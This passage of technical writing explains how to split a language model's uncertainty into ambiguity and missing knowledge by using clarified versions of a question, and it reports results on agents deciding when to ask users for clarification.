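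*Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) describes a 2023 method by Hou and colleagues that separates these cases by generating several clarified versions of a question and comparing the model's answers to them. For Georgia, the total entropy is 0.693 nats, but it falls to zero once the question specifies the country or the state. All of the uncertainty therefore comes from ambiguity, which Hou and colleagues count as aleatoric. For the church, the model's answers are just as divided after any rewording, so the uncertainty is epistemic.

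The calculation has the same form as mutual information in a BNN, but disagreement between predictions here is aleatoric rather than epistemic, because the predictions come from clarified versions of the input with the weights fixed, whereas a BNN varies the weights for a fixed input. The method therefore doesn't need a posterior over the weights.

Estimating ambiguity may not require a model to answer the clarified questions. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) estimates it from the clarifications alone, so gaps in the answering model's knowledge cannot distort the estimate. This estimate is enough to decide whether to ask the user for clarification, but deciding whether to abstain still requires the model's answers. The estimate also depends on another model to generate the relevant clarifications. If that model leaves out the US state, the question about Georgia looks unambiguous.

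Separating the sources of uncertainty has helped language model agents. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) adapted two benchmarks, one of online shopping and one of simulated household tasks, by removing necessary information from half the tasks, so that an agent should ask for clarification only on those. It scored agents by F1, which is high only if an agent asks in most cases where it should and rarely asks when it shouldn't.

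Averaged over five language models, the method's F1 on the household tasks was 73% higher than one existing uncertainty approach's and 36% higher than another's. On the shopping tasks, it had the highest F1 for all five models. The method works through prompts, and the approaches it was compared with differ from it in more than whether they separate the sources of uncertainty. The result therefore supports identifying what an agent is uncertain about, but it does not show that a BNN's split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty would identify it.
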